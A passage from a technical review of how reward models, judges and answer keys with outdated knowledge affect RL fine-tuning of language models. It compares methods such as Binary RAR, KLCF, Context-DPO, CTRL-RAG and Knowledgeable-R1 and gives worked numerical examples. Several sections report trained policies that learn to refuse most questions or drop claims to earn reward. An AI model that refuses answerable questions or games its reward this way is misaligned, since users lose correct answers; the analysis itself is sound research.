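Questions about current office-holders are also a recognisable kind. A judge whose training data ended before several elections would reject many right answers to questions like "Who is the president of X?" If refusals earned partial credit, the policy might stop answering all such questions, including those about presidents who are still in office. The experiment included no changed facts, so this is an inference, but these refusals would be a larger loss than a few wrong names. They would not be visible in overall accuracy. In Yue and Vance's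 runs, policies trained by the judges refused about as many known answers in total as policies trained with random rejections, and only a breakdown by kind of question showed the difference.

Rejecting right answers can also harm the trained model when the rejections are spread across every kind of question. On NQ-Open, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because it listed too few accepted wordings. The Llama policy trained with that key refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to everything.

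### When the policy rarely gives the current answer

Even a perfect reward model can reward only the answers that a policy writes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in a text game where they controlled both what a model had learned and what it then observed. In most games, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few, the lock has changed and only a hammer opens the chest. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game.

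If the lock has changed in a share v of games, the probability that it has changed after k failed attempts with the key is

v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With v at 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who switched with exactly these probabilities, and the models learned to do the same. They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. This made the models' choices more decisive in both directions, rather than just strengthening the habit of using the key, which wins most games. After one failure, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%, and after two it rose from 56% to 77%.

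This worked only when the models already tried the hammer often enough. In another set of experiments, the researchers made early switching rarer in the original games. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. With about 35 such groups, half of the runs learned to switch, and with about 80, nine in ten did. Several of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more training, since 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when the researchers trained them four to eight times as much.

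For a changed fact, the number of useful groups depends on how often the policy gives the current answer. If it says "India" once in a thousand answers, about 0.8% of groups of eight will include "India", so producing 35 useful groups would take about 4,400 groups on that question. The figure of 35 comes from one game and one training recipe, so this only illustrates the scale. But with an outdated reward model, no group is useful however many are sampled, because the model never ranks "India" first.

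One way around the limit is to add the correct answer to the group. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) does this when teaching a model facts from new documents, so that training has something correct to reinforce when all of the model's own attempts fail. The reward must score the added answer as correct, so this method wouldn't help if a judge rejected that answer because of outdated stored knowledge.

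The game also suggests how errors about a few facts could spread. Runs almost always learned to switch for all nine test rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer's equivalent for one rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. Similarly, if a reward model repeatedly penalises answers that follow a document against older knowledge, a policy that answers from documents might learn to distrust documents that contradict its memory, including on questions the reward model never scored. No one seems to have tested this, and such a habit could matter more than the errors about individual facts.

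### Checking answers against saved web pages

Chen and colleagues propose a reward that depends less on stored facts, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). For each training question, they searched Google in advance and saved up to ten web pages. During training, the language model Qwen3-32B compared the policy's whole answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 0 if Qwen3-32B found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

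For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short answers that were wrong fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Training on a language model's general quality ratings, without documents, slightly raised the share of false claims in long answers, to 65.4%.

Most of the improvement came from the policy leaving out claims and declining questions. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed. On PopQA, the policy declined to answer 55% of questions. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had become better at withholding wrong answers without learning new correct ones.

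Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, later ran Binary RAR as a baseline and found smaller gains. Average scores on five tests of long answers rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B, and they fell slightly for Qwen3-4B. Their measure depends on the number of supported claims as well as the share, so it favours short answers less. This may not fully explain the smaller gains, because a trained model that drops false claims and keeps true ones should also score higher on this measure. Luo, Peng and colleagues also used different training questions.

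For a changed fact, the reward depends on the saved pages. If they name India, an answer of "China" contradicts them and scores 0, while "India" scores 1. But each search used the answer already in the dataset as its query. If that answer was "China", the search could easily have returned older pages that agree with it. If the saved pages include both old and new ones, each answer contradicts some of them, and both might score 0. An answer that leaves out the country would then score higher than either.

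Declining to answer earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. So if a policy usually says "China", sometimes "I don't know" and almost never "India", training removes "China", but the reward doesn't favor "India" over "I don't know". Qwen3-32B also has stored facts of its own, and the results don't show how often it misses a contradiction because the policy's answer matches those facts.

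### Rewarding what the base model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their method, KLCF, aims to make a policy state more of what its base model already knows and less of what it doesn't. Preparation has four steps:

1. The base model answers each training question eight times.
2. Another model splits the answers into separate claims.
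3. A checker compares each claim with a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025 and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims become a checklist for the question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small reward model to estimate how likely a claim is to be true.

Training involves no further searching. The policy earns a reward for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small reward model scores highly. With Qwen2.5-14B, the share of supported facts on one biography test rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, a test of long answers, coverage rose from 0.61 to 0.78, and precision rose slightly. Both the checklist and the small reward model were necessary. With only the small reward model, precision rose further, but coverage on another test fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

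A current answer can enter the checklist only if the base model gives it at least once in eight attempts. The chance of this is 83% if the model says "India" 20% of the time, and 34% if it says "India" 5% of the time. If none of the attempts gives the current answer, the checklist has no entry for it, and training can at best make "China" less likely. Li and colleagues accept this limit. They want the model to honestly express what it has already learned, not to learn new facts, and they acknowledge that the method could reinforce the base model's mistakes.

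Checking against Wikipedia is meant to catch those mistakes, but a fixed copy misses facts that changed later. If a president left office in August 2025, the checklist would still include the old name as a supported claim, and the policy would lose reward for giving the new one. The next table compares how the two designs would handle changed facts. Neither paper tested this, so the entries are inferred from each method's rules.

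| Situation | Binary RAR | KLCF |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is current, and the model sometimes says "India" | Rewards "India" and rejects "China" | Puts "India" on the checklist if it appears in the eight answers |
| Evidence is current, and the model never says "India" | Rejects "China" and rewards silence | Scores "China" low and has no entry for "India" |
| Evidence is outdated | Rewards "China" and rejects "India" | Puts "China" on the checklist and counts "India" as a contradiction |

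The size of the penalty also differs. Suppose a long answer covers a checklist of ten facts, one of them outdated. Giving the current version of that fact would lower the checklist's two scores by 0.1 each. With the weights that Li and colleagues used, this would reduce the total reward by 0.05, plus whatever the small reward model takes off. Under Binary RAR, the same disagreement with an outdated page would remove the entire reward of 1. KLCF therefore penalizes a long answer less for including one newer fact, but for the same reason it does less to remove one outdated claim.

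### Reward models that are cautious about the unfamiliar

An older idea is to make the reward model give unfamiliar claims low scores. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that reward models give unfamiliar claims scores like those that such claims had in their training data. If those scores were high, the reward model overestimates unfamiliar claims, and the policy learns to invent more of them. The researchers argued that these overestimates do more harm than scoring true claims too low.

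One experiment compared two reward models built from Llama 2 7B. The standard one was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, which included many true facts that Llama had never learned. The conservative one was trained on answers written by Llama itself. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the conservative reward model learned to give low scores to answers on those subjects. The table shows the share of true facts in the text written by the policies trained with each reward model.

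| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 47% | 45% |
| With the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

This caution could favor outdated answers when a fact changes. The outdated answer is familiar, whereas the current one may be a name the reward model has hardly seen, such as a newly elected politician. Lee and colleagues' judges accepted a new name more easily when it was obscure, but a conservative reward model would score an unknown name low. The reward margin would fall even though the reward model held no firm belief about the new office-holder. Adding documents to the prompt might prevent this if the reward model learned to treat names supported by a document as familiar, but Kang and colleagues didn't use documents.

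### The nearest tests with changed facts

No published study appears to follow a real changed fact through to a trained policy. The two closest pieces of evidence each replace part of that process with something simpler.

The first involves facts that really changed, but no reward model. *SearchGym* (2026) audited the training data for Search-R1, a method that teaches language models to search, after a training run with it became unstable and collapsed. The reference answers dated from before 2019. About 21% of the examples had defects, most commonly an answer that depended on the date (12.75% of examples). One reference answer ranks India's economy as the world's seventh largest, so a policy that searched and reported the current rank would get no reward. These outdated answers may have contributed to the collapse, but an audit can't show how much, and the data had other defects.

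Replacing exact matching with a judge would not solve this problem if the judge followed the references faithfully, as developers tell judges to do. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models on new information with GRPO, prompts its judge to grade only by the reference answer and to use no outside knowledge. This instruction is right when the references are current, although a similar one only partly worked on GPT-4o in Lee and colleagues' test.

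Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) come closer to the full process in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. They studied small language models that keep learning from a stream of true and false claims. A judge had to approve each claim before the model could train on it. The stream included 100 simulated updates to facts that the model already knew. The researchers made these updates by taking invented facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs real facts with invented ones, and treating them as the new truth. For about half of the claims, the judge also saw a sentence from a source, and the prompt said that the source was correct.

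The table shows how often two judges accepted true claims.

| Claim | phi4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| New fact about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| Update to a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| New fact about an invented person, without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Update to a known fact, without a source | 4% | 1% |

The comparison between the first two rows uses the control proposed earlier for reward models. Phi4 accepted nearly every sourced claim about invented people, so it could use a source. It rejected most sourced updates, which suggests that its stored facts got in the way. The gap between the two acceptance rates was smaller for Llama, which rejected updates partly because it was strict in general.

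The trained models learned close to the same share of updates as the judges accepted. When half of the updates came with a source, phi4 accepted about 17% of all updates and Llama about 21%, and the models trained on the accepted claims learned 19% and 23%. With a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, the model learned 90%, so the judges' decisions were what limited learning. When Metales and Grabenheinrich let claims skip the judge if a trusted source stated the same thing, the share learned rose to 47% and 46%. Outdated sources make this route less effective. In a separate test with a simulated judge, the share learned fell from 63% to 48% when 30% of the sourced updates came with an outdated source.

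These figures may not predict the effect of reward models, for two reasons. First, the updates were false, so there was good reason to reject them, which would not be true of a real change supported by several reports. Second, the judge filtered data for supervised training and did not supply a reward. A filter that rejects "India" leaves the model's old answer unchanged, but a reward model that prefers "China" would do more damage, because it would train the policy to give the outdated answer more often, even if the policy had started with the current one.

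## Rewarding fidelity to documents when the documents may be outdated

A developer who suspects that a reward model's stored facts are outdated could try to keep them out of the score and reward the policy for following its documents instead. This works when the documents are current, but if they are outdated, it can teach a policy that already knew the current answer to give the old one. The experiments that trained policies this way did not use facts that had changed. Other experiments used changed facts but did not train policies, so any estimate of the harm has to combine results from both.

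### Preferring the passage's answer to the true one

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method of this kind in *Context-DPO*. They first built ConFiQA, a benchmark of questions paired with false passages. They took facts about popular subjects from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage around each fact, and then replaced the correct answer throughout with a false one. One question is who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In its passage, Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States.

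Each training pair starts from a false passage and a question. The preferred response reasons from the passage (in one example, to "Željko Komšić"), and the rejected one reasons from the true facts (to "Charles III"). The researchers then applied ordinary DPO to these pairs. The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer to questions involving a single false fact.

| Model | Before training | After supervised training on the preferred responses | After Context-DPO |
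|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Supervised training on the preferred responses changed almost nothing, which suggests that the gain depended on including the true answer as the rejected response. GPT-4o, which had no such training, gave the passage's answer only 12.1% of the time. Bi and colleagues count this as a shortcoming, although the passages' answers were all false.

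The researchers used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check whether the models had become worse at ordinary questions. Accuracy on its main measure changed by at most about two percentage points, with Mistral-7B falling from 54.7% to 52.7%. But these prompts contained no passage, so the result shows that the models kept their knowledge without showing whether they would use it against a wrong passage, which the training had discouraged. Asked which country has the most people, a model trained this way will probably answer "India" when given a population table from 2026 and "China" when given an almanac from 2015.

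### A reward for depending on a document

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward an answer for how much more likely a document makes it. The policy's own probabilities supply the score, so no reward model's outdated memory can affect it. Let P(y | q, D) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to question q with documents D. The researchers remove the supporting documents one at a time and find the one, d*, whose removal lowers this probability most. The document's contribution is

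E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − log P(y | q, D without d*)

and the contrastive likelihood reward is

reward = E(y) / √T if E(y) is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise

where T is the answer's length in tokens. Without a length adjustment, the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers.

The next table applies the formula to four-token answers with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.1. The most populous country in the policy's stored knowledge is China in the first two rows and India in the last two.

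| Document | Answer | Probability without it | Probability with it | E(y) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 table | India | 10% | 80% | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| 2026 table | China | 85% | 15% | −1.73 | 0 |
| 2015 almanac | India | 80% | 10% | −2.08 | 0 |
| 2015 almanac | China | 20% | 90% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The reward is large when a document overrides the policy's stored knowledge, whichever of the two is correct, and close to zero when they agree. If the policy already answered "India" 90% of the time and the table raised this to 95%, E(y) would be 0.05, which is below the threshold.

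Tan and colleagues recognise that this reward can produce answers that are "faithfully wrong". To prevent this, they scale the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group of answers, then multiply it by 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and by 0 if it doesn't. If the reference is current, "China" then gets no reward from the almanac. If the reference is outdated and the table is current, "India" scores 0 because it doesn't match the reference, and "China" scores 0 because it gets no contribution from the table, so the policy learns nothing. If the reference and the document are both outdated, "China" gets the full reward.

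The training questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which label the documents that support each answer. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, average accuracy on seven tests was 81.6% after supervised training. Further training raised it to 83.6% with a reward for matching the reference, 83.8% with the contrastive reward and 85.0% with the product of the two. On PRGB, a test designed to separate the use of documents from memory, the corresponding figures were 84.7%, 86.7%, 88.1% and 89.4%, so the gains from the contrastive reward and the product were slightly larger there. Without reasoning, the contrastive reward only tied with the reference-matching reward on PRGB, at 76.6%.

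Training again caused little apparent loss of knowledge. Accuracy without documents stayed about the same during training, and the final 30-billion-parameter model scored 27.9%, compared with 29.1% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not handle cases where the documents are wrong and the model's memory is right.

### Rewarding correct memory against a wrong passage

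*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses ConFiQA for the opposite purpose. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards the true answer whether or not the passage supports it. A policy given the passage about Bobby Moore would earn a reward for answering "Charles III" and none for answering "Željko Komšić".

A policy given a false passage may never produce the true answer, and GRPO can reinforce only sampled answers. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore has the policy answer each question both with and without the passage. It then treats the answers written without the passage as if the policy had been given it, and compares all the answers in one pool.

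Suppose the passage is the 2015 almanac. The policy answers "China" all four times with the almanac in the prompt and "India" all four times without it. Ordinary GRPO with the almanac in the prompt would give every answer a reward of 0, so the policy would learn nothing. When all eight answers are pooled, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so "India" has an advantage of +1 and "China" has an advantage of −1. Training then makes "India" more likely even with the almanac in the prompt.

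If the table is from 2026 and the policy's memory is outdated, the table gives "India" and the memory gives "China", and "India" again has an advantage of +1. But Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies the penalty on remembered answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1 to keep the policy using its memory. On ConFiQA this factor settled at 0.01 within eight steps. "China" would then have an advantage of only −0.01, although reinforcing "India" would still reduce the share of "China" answers.

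The table compares Knowledgeable-R1 with ordinary GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B. "Right" memory means that the model answered the question correctly without a passage.

| Memory | Passage | Multi-step questions, GRPO | Multi-step questions, Knowledgeable-R1 | Single-fact questions, GRPO | Single-fact questions, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
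| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Most of the benefit came on multi-step questions with a wrong passage, where accuracy rose by 33 points. On the same questions, accuracy fell by 3 points when memory was wrong and the passage was right, which is the relevant case when memory is outdated. The paper's claim of no degradation with accurate passages is slightly overstated, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.8% on one set of multi-step questions with correct passages, compared with 78.1% under GRPO. This kind of gap closed, and most of the benefit remained, when the answers written with the passage were given more weight.

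The test also doesn't single out outdated facts that the policy is confident about. The policy may not be able to tell these from correct ones, so if it learned to keep its confident answers, it could keep "China" despite the 2026 table. The paper briefly considers changed facts, such as a country moving its capital. It gives answers based on the passage an additional advantage term on the assumption that retrieved text is usually more up to date, which doesn't hold for an old document.

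### Training selective trust

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tried to keep a policy from rejecting good context along with bad. Their method, SCOPE, starts from questions that a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong after a misleading hint, such as a false search snippet or answer key. It treats the correct response as preferred and the misled response as rejected. It then trains on this same pair under four prompts in equal shares: one with no added context, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with an irrelevant text.

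They tested the result on MIST, a set of 1,000 questions, each in the same four versions. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| DPO on misleading prompts only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

After training only on misleading prompts, the model did worse with a correct hint than with no hint. SCOPE avoided this problem and made the model almost as resistant to misleading hints. With Qwen3-4B, it cut the share of correct answers that a misleading hint turned wrong from 35.0% to 16.3%. A warning in the prompt cut that share to 18.3% without any training, but accuracy without a hint fell by about two points.

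The preferred response is the same under all four prompts, so the pairs never reward a model for changing its answer because of the context. A model could satisfy all of them by ignoring the context. Llama gained 8 points from a correct hint after SCOPE training, compared with 9 before, so SCOPE seems to have preserved its existing use of hints rather than taught it when context should override stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues also excluded questions whose answers change over time.

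The next table shows which answer each of the four training rules would reward for the population question, assuming the answer key is correct.

| Memory and evidence | Context-DPO | CTRL-RAG, contrastive reward only | Knowledgeable-R1 | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | No such pairs | India, little or no reward | India | India |
| Memory right, evidence wrong | China | China | India | India |
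| Memory wrong, evidence right | No such pairs | India, large reward | India | Few or no such pairs |
| Both wrong | No such pairs | China, little or no reward | India, if any attempt gives it | Few or no such pairs |

Context-DPO has no training pairs that combine an outdated memory with a current document, but it trains models to follow the document, so they should still answer "India". Knowledgeable-R1 and SCOPE reward the right answer in the second row only because the answer key contains it. If the key were outdated, they would reward "China" instead.

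### What an outdated document does to a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tested this second row with real changes. Its 317 reversals come from medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent that had told courts to defer to government agencies. The first of its two measures is

poisoning rate = questions right alone but wrong with an outdated document / questions right alone

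Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document. When it was given an outdated document and told to follow it, the model got 39 of those 51 wrong, a poisoning rate of 76%.

The strength of the instruction made a large difference. The neutral prompt gave the document's year but no advice on using it. The stronger prompt called the outdated document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. These are the poisoning rates for two small models.

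| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform rules | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 in medicine when given a single outdated document, but only 12 of 46 in law. The documents were one-line statements of a recommended approach, so a full guideline with more context might mislead less.

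Context-DPO trains models to do what an instruction to follow documents asks, so these figures give a rough idea of how much harm such training could do when the document is outdated. The benefit is just as large when the document is current. Given the matching up-to-date statement and the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B answered 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly.

These counts give a rough break-even point for following documents. Qwen2.5-7B gets 86 answers right by following documents that are current and about 12 by following outdated ones, compared with 51 from memory, so following documents is better when more than 53% of them are current. Llama-3.1-70B gets 87 right with current documents, 6 with outdated ones and 64 from memory, which raises the threshold to 72%. A policy that answers more questions correctly from memory needs more reliable documents before a reward for fidelity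 helps it.

### The same document before and after it expires

The second measure tests whether a model notices that a document no longer applies:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after its replacement

For each of 50 reversals with a clear date of change, the researchers showed each model the same historical document twice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. A model that always follows the document scores 0, and one that always switches at the right time scores 1. Two further versions of the prompt also gave the date the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

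| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The paper treats the low scores in the first column as a failure to use dates. But a guideline from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, and a model would need stored knowledge of any change to tell whether it has been replaced. Once the prompt supplied the end date, models only had to compare two dates, and the large ones almost always got it right.

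The models in this test chose between two given answers, which is close to what a judge does, so the result may carry over to large judges better than most findings about models that answer questions. It is less informative about scalar reward models, which score answers without stating a choice.

Labelling a document as outdated may not be enough. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B about each document's status, it called all 87 outdated medical documents superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still answered 35 of the 53 questions in that comparison incorrectly. Developers should test whether a reward model's scores change with a document's status, as well as whether the model can identify that status.

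### Outdated reference answers

Answer keys have the same problem, and Jiang and colleagues measured it in five popular test sets. They selected the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the listed answers and with the answers of eight language models. Let y be the listed answer, y* the current one and ŷ the model's. Their three metrics are

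dataset drift score = share of questions with y ≠ y*

evaluation misleading rate = share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y

temporal alignment gap = share with ŷ = y* − share with ŷ = y

Suppose 30 of 100 time-sensitive questions have outdated listed answers. A model gives the current answer to 15 of the 30 and the old answer to 10, and it gets 40 of the other 70 right. The drift score is 30%, and the misleading rate is 15%. The model matches the current facts 55 times and the listed answers 50 times, so the alignment gap is 5 points.

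All three metrics cover only time-sensitive questions, so the published drift scores overstate the problem for a whole test set. The fourth column shows each score multiplied by the share of questions that are time-sensitive.

| Test set | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated among those | Outdated among all questions | Misleading rate, across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 9.2–19.9% |
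| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 10.5–22.5% |

Some of these figures look too high. A correct current answer can be marked wrong only if the listed answer is outdated, so the misleading rate should not exceed the drift score. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate was 24.06% and the drift score was 24.19%. If both figures were accurate, the model would have given the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed, yet it did so for only 37% of time-sensitive questions overall. It is more likely that the language model that compared the answers was inconsistent. The web search also made errors, since human checkers accepted only about 90% of its answers.

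The policy's documents may be as outdated as the answer key. BoolQ supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question. Qwen2.5-7B's alignment gap was 2.7 points in favour of current facts without the passages, but 12.2 points in favour of the listed answers with them. A reward that checked both the passage and the answer key would favour the old answer because the two agree. ConFiQA is also outdated, as its record of true facts for the Bobby Moore item still lists Joe Biden as head of state of the United States.

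### Giving the reward model dates, sources and a rule

A reward model that scores answers against documents needs the date the question is about, the period when each document applied, and the publisher of each document. It also needs a rule for resolving conflicts, which could let a document override the model's stored knowledge only if the document applied on the date in question. When nobody knows when a document stopped applying, a newer document on the same fact should take precedence if its source is at least as reliable.

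A simpler rule, "newest wins", would fail on recent forgeries and on questions about the past.

Researchers have tested parts of such a rule, mostly in systems that answer questions. *Stale-Document Poisoning* includes a method for ranking documents before a model sees them:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says it replaces something

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The almanac, with a similarity of 0.8 and a recency of 0, scores 0.40. A 2026 table with a similarity of 0.7 and a recency of 1 scores 0.85 and ranks first. Swapping the two dates would put the almanac first, by 0.90 to 0.35.

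With correct dates, this ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the rate stayed above 50% in all four tests. Without dates, the effect was small. With wrong dates, the method never selected the current document and did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

Discounting older pages in search involves a related trade-off. When *HoH* did this, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the relevant current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Age is a poor guide to whether a page still applies, because a page can remain correct for years without an edit.

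Outdated passages can lower a model's score even when the prompt includes dates. The prompts in *HoH* gave the current date and each passage's date, with an instruction to prioritise the newest information. Answers earned 1 point if right, 0 if the model expressed uncertainty and −1 if wrong. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 88.7 points per 100 questions and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.1. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, their averages fell to 67.0 and 34.6 respectively.

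Scores also depended on the order of the passages. With the newest first, Llama-3.1-70B scored 79.5 and Qwen2.5-7B only 6.7. With the oldest first, Llama scored 54.0 and Qwen 52.2. A developer who gives a reward model several dated documents should therefore try them in more than one order.

Stating when a document stopped applying has produced the best results so far, at least for large models. A developer could include that date in the reward model's prompt or use it to limit a reward for fidelity. In CTRL-RAG, for example, the contrastive reward could count only documents that apply on the date in question. The answer "China" would then get no reward for matching the almanac, but the policy would also learn nothing from that group of answers unless another reward was given for the correct answer, "India".

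Developers could also teach the rule with preference pairs like the altered-table pairs proposed earlier, but changing the question's date instead of the document. The preferred answer would switch once the question's date was late enough for the document to be outdated, so a reward model that always followed the document could not predict both preferences. *HoH* has about 96,000 questions, which is enough to try this. However, its dates record when Wikipedia changed, which may be well after the fact itself changed.

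Reliable dates for when claims stopped being true are likely to be the hardest data to find. A court decision or a new medical guideline has its own date, and the internet standards in Shah and colleagues' study have a public record of replacements. But the date when India's population overtook China's is only an estimate.
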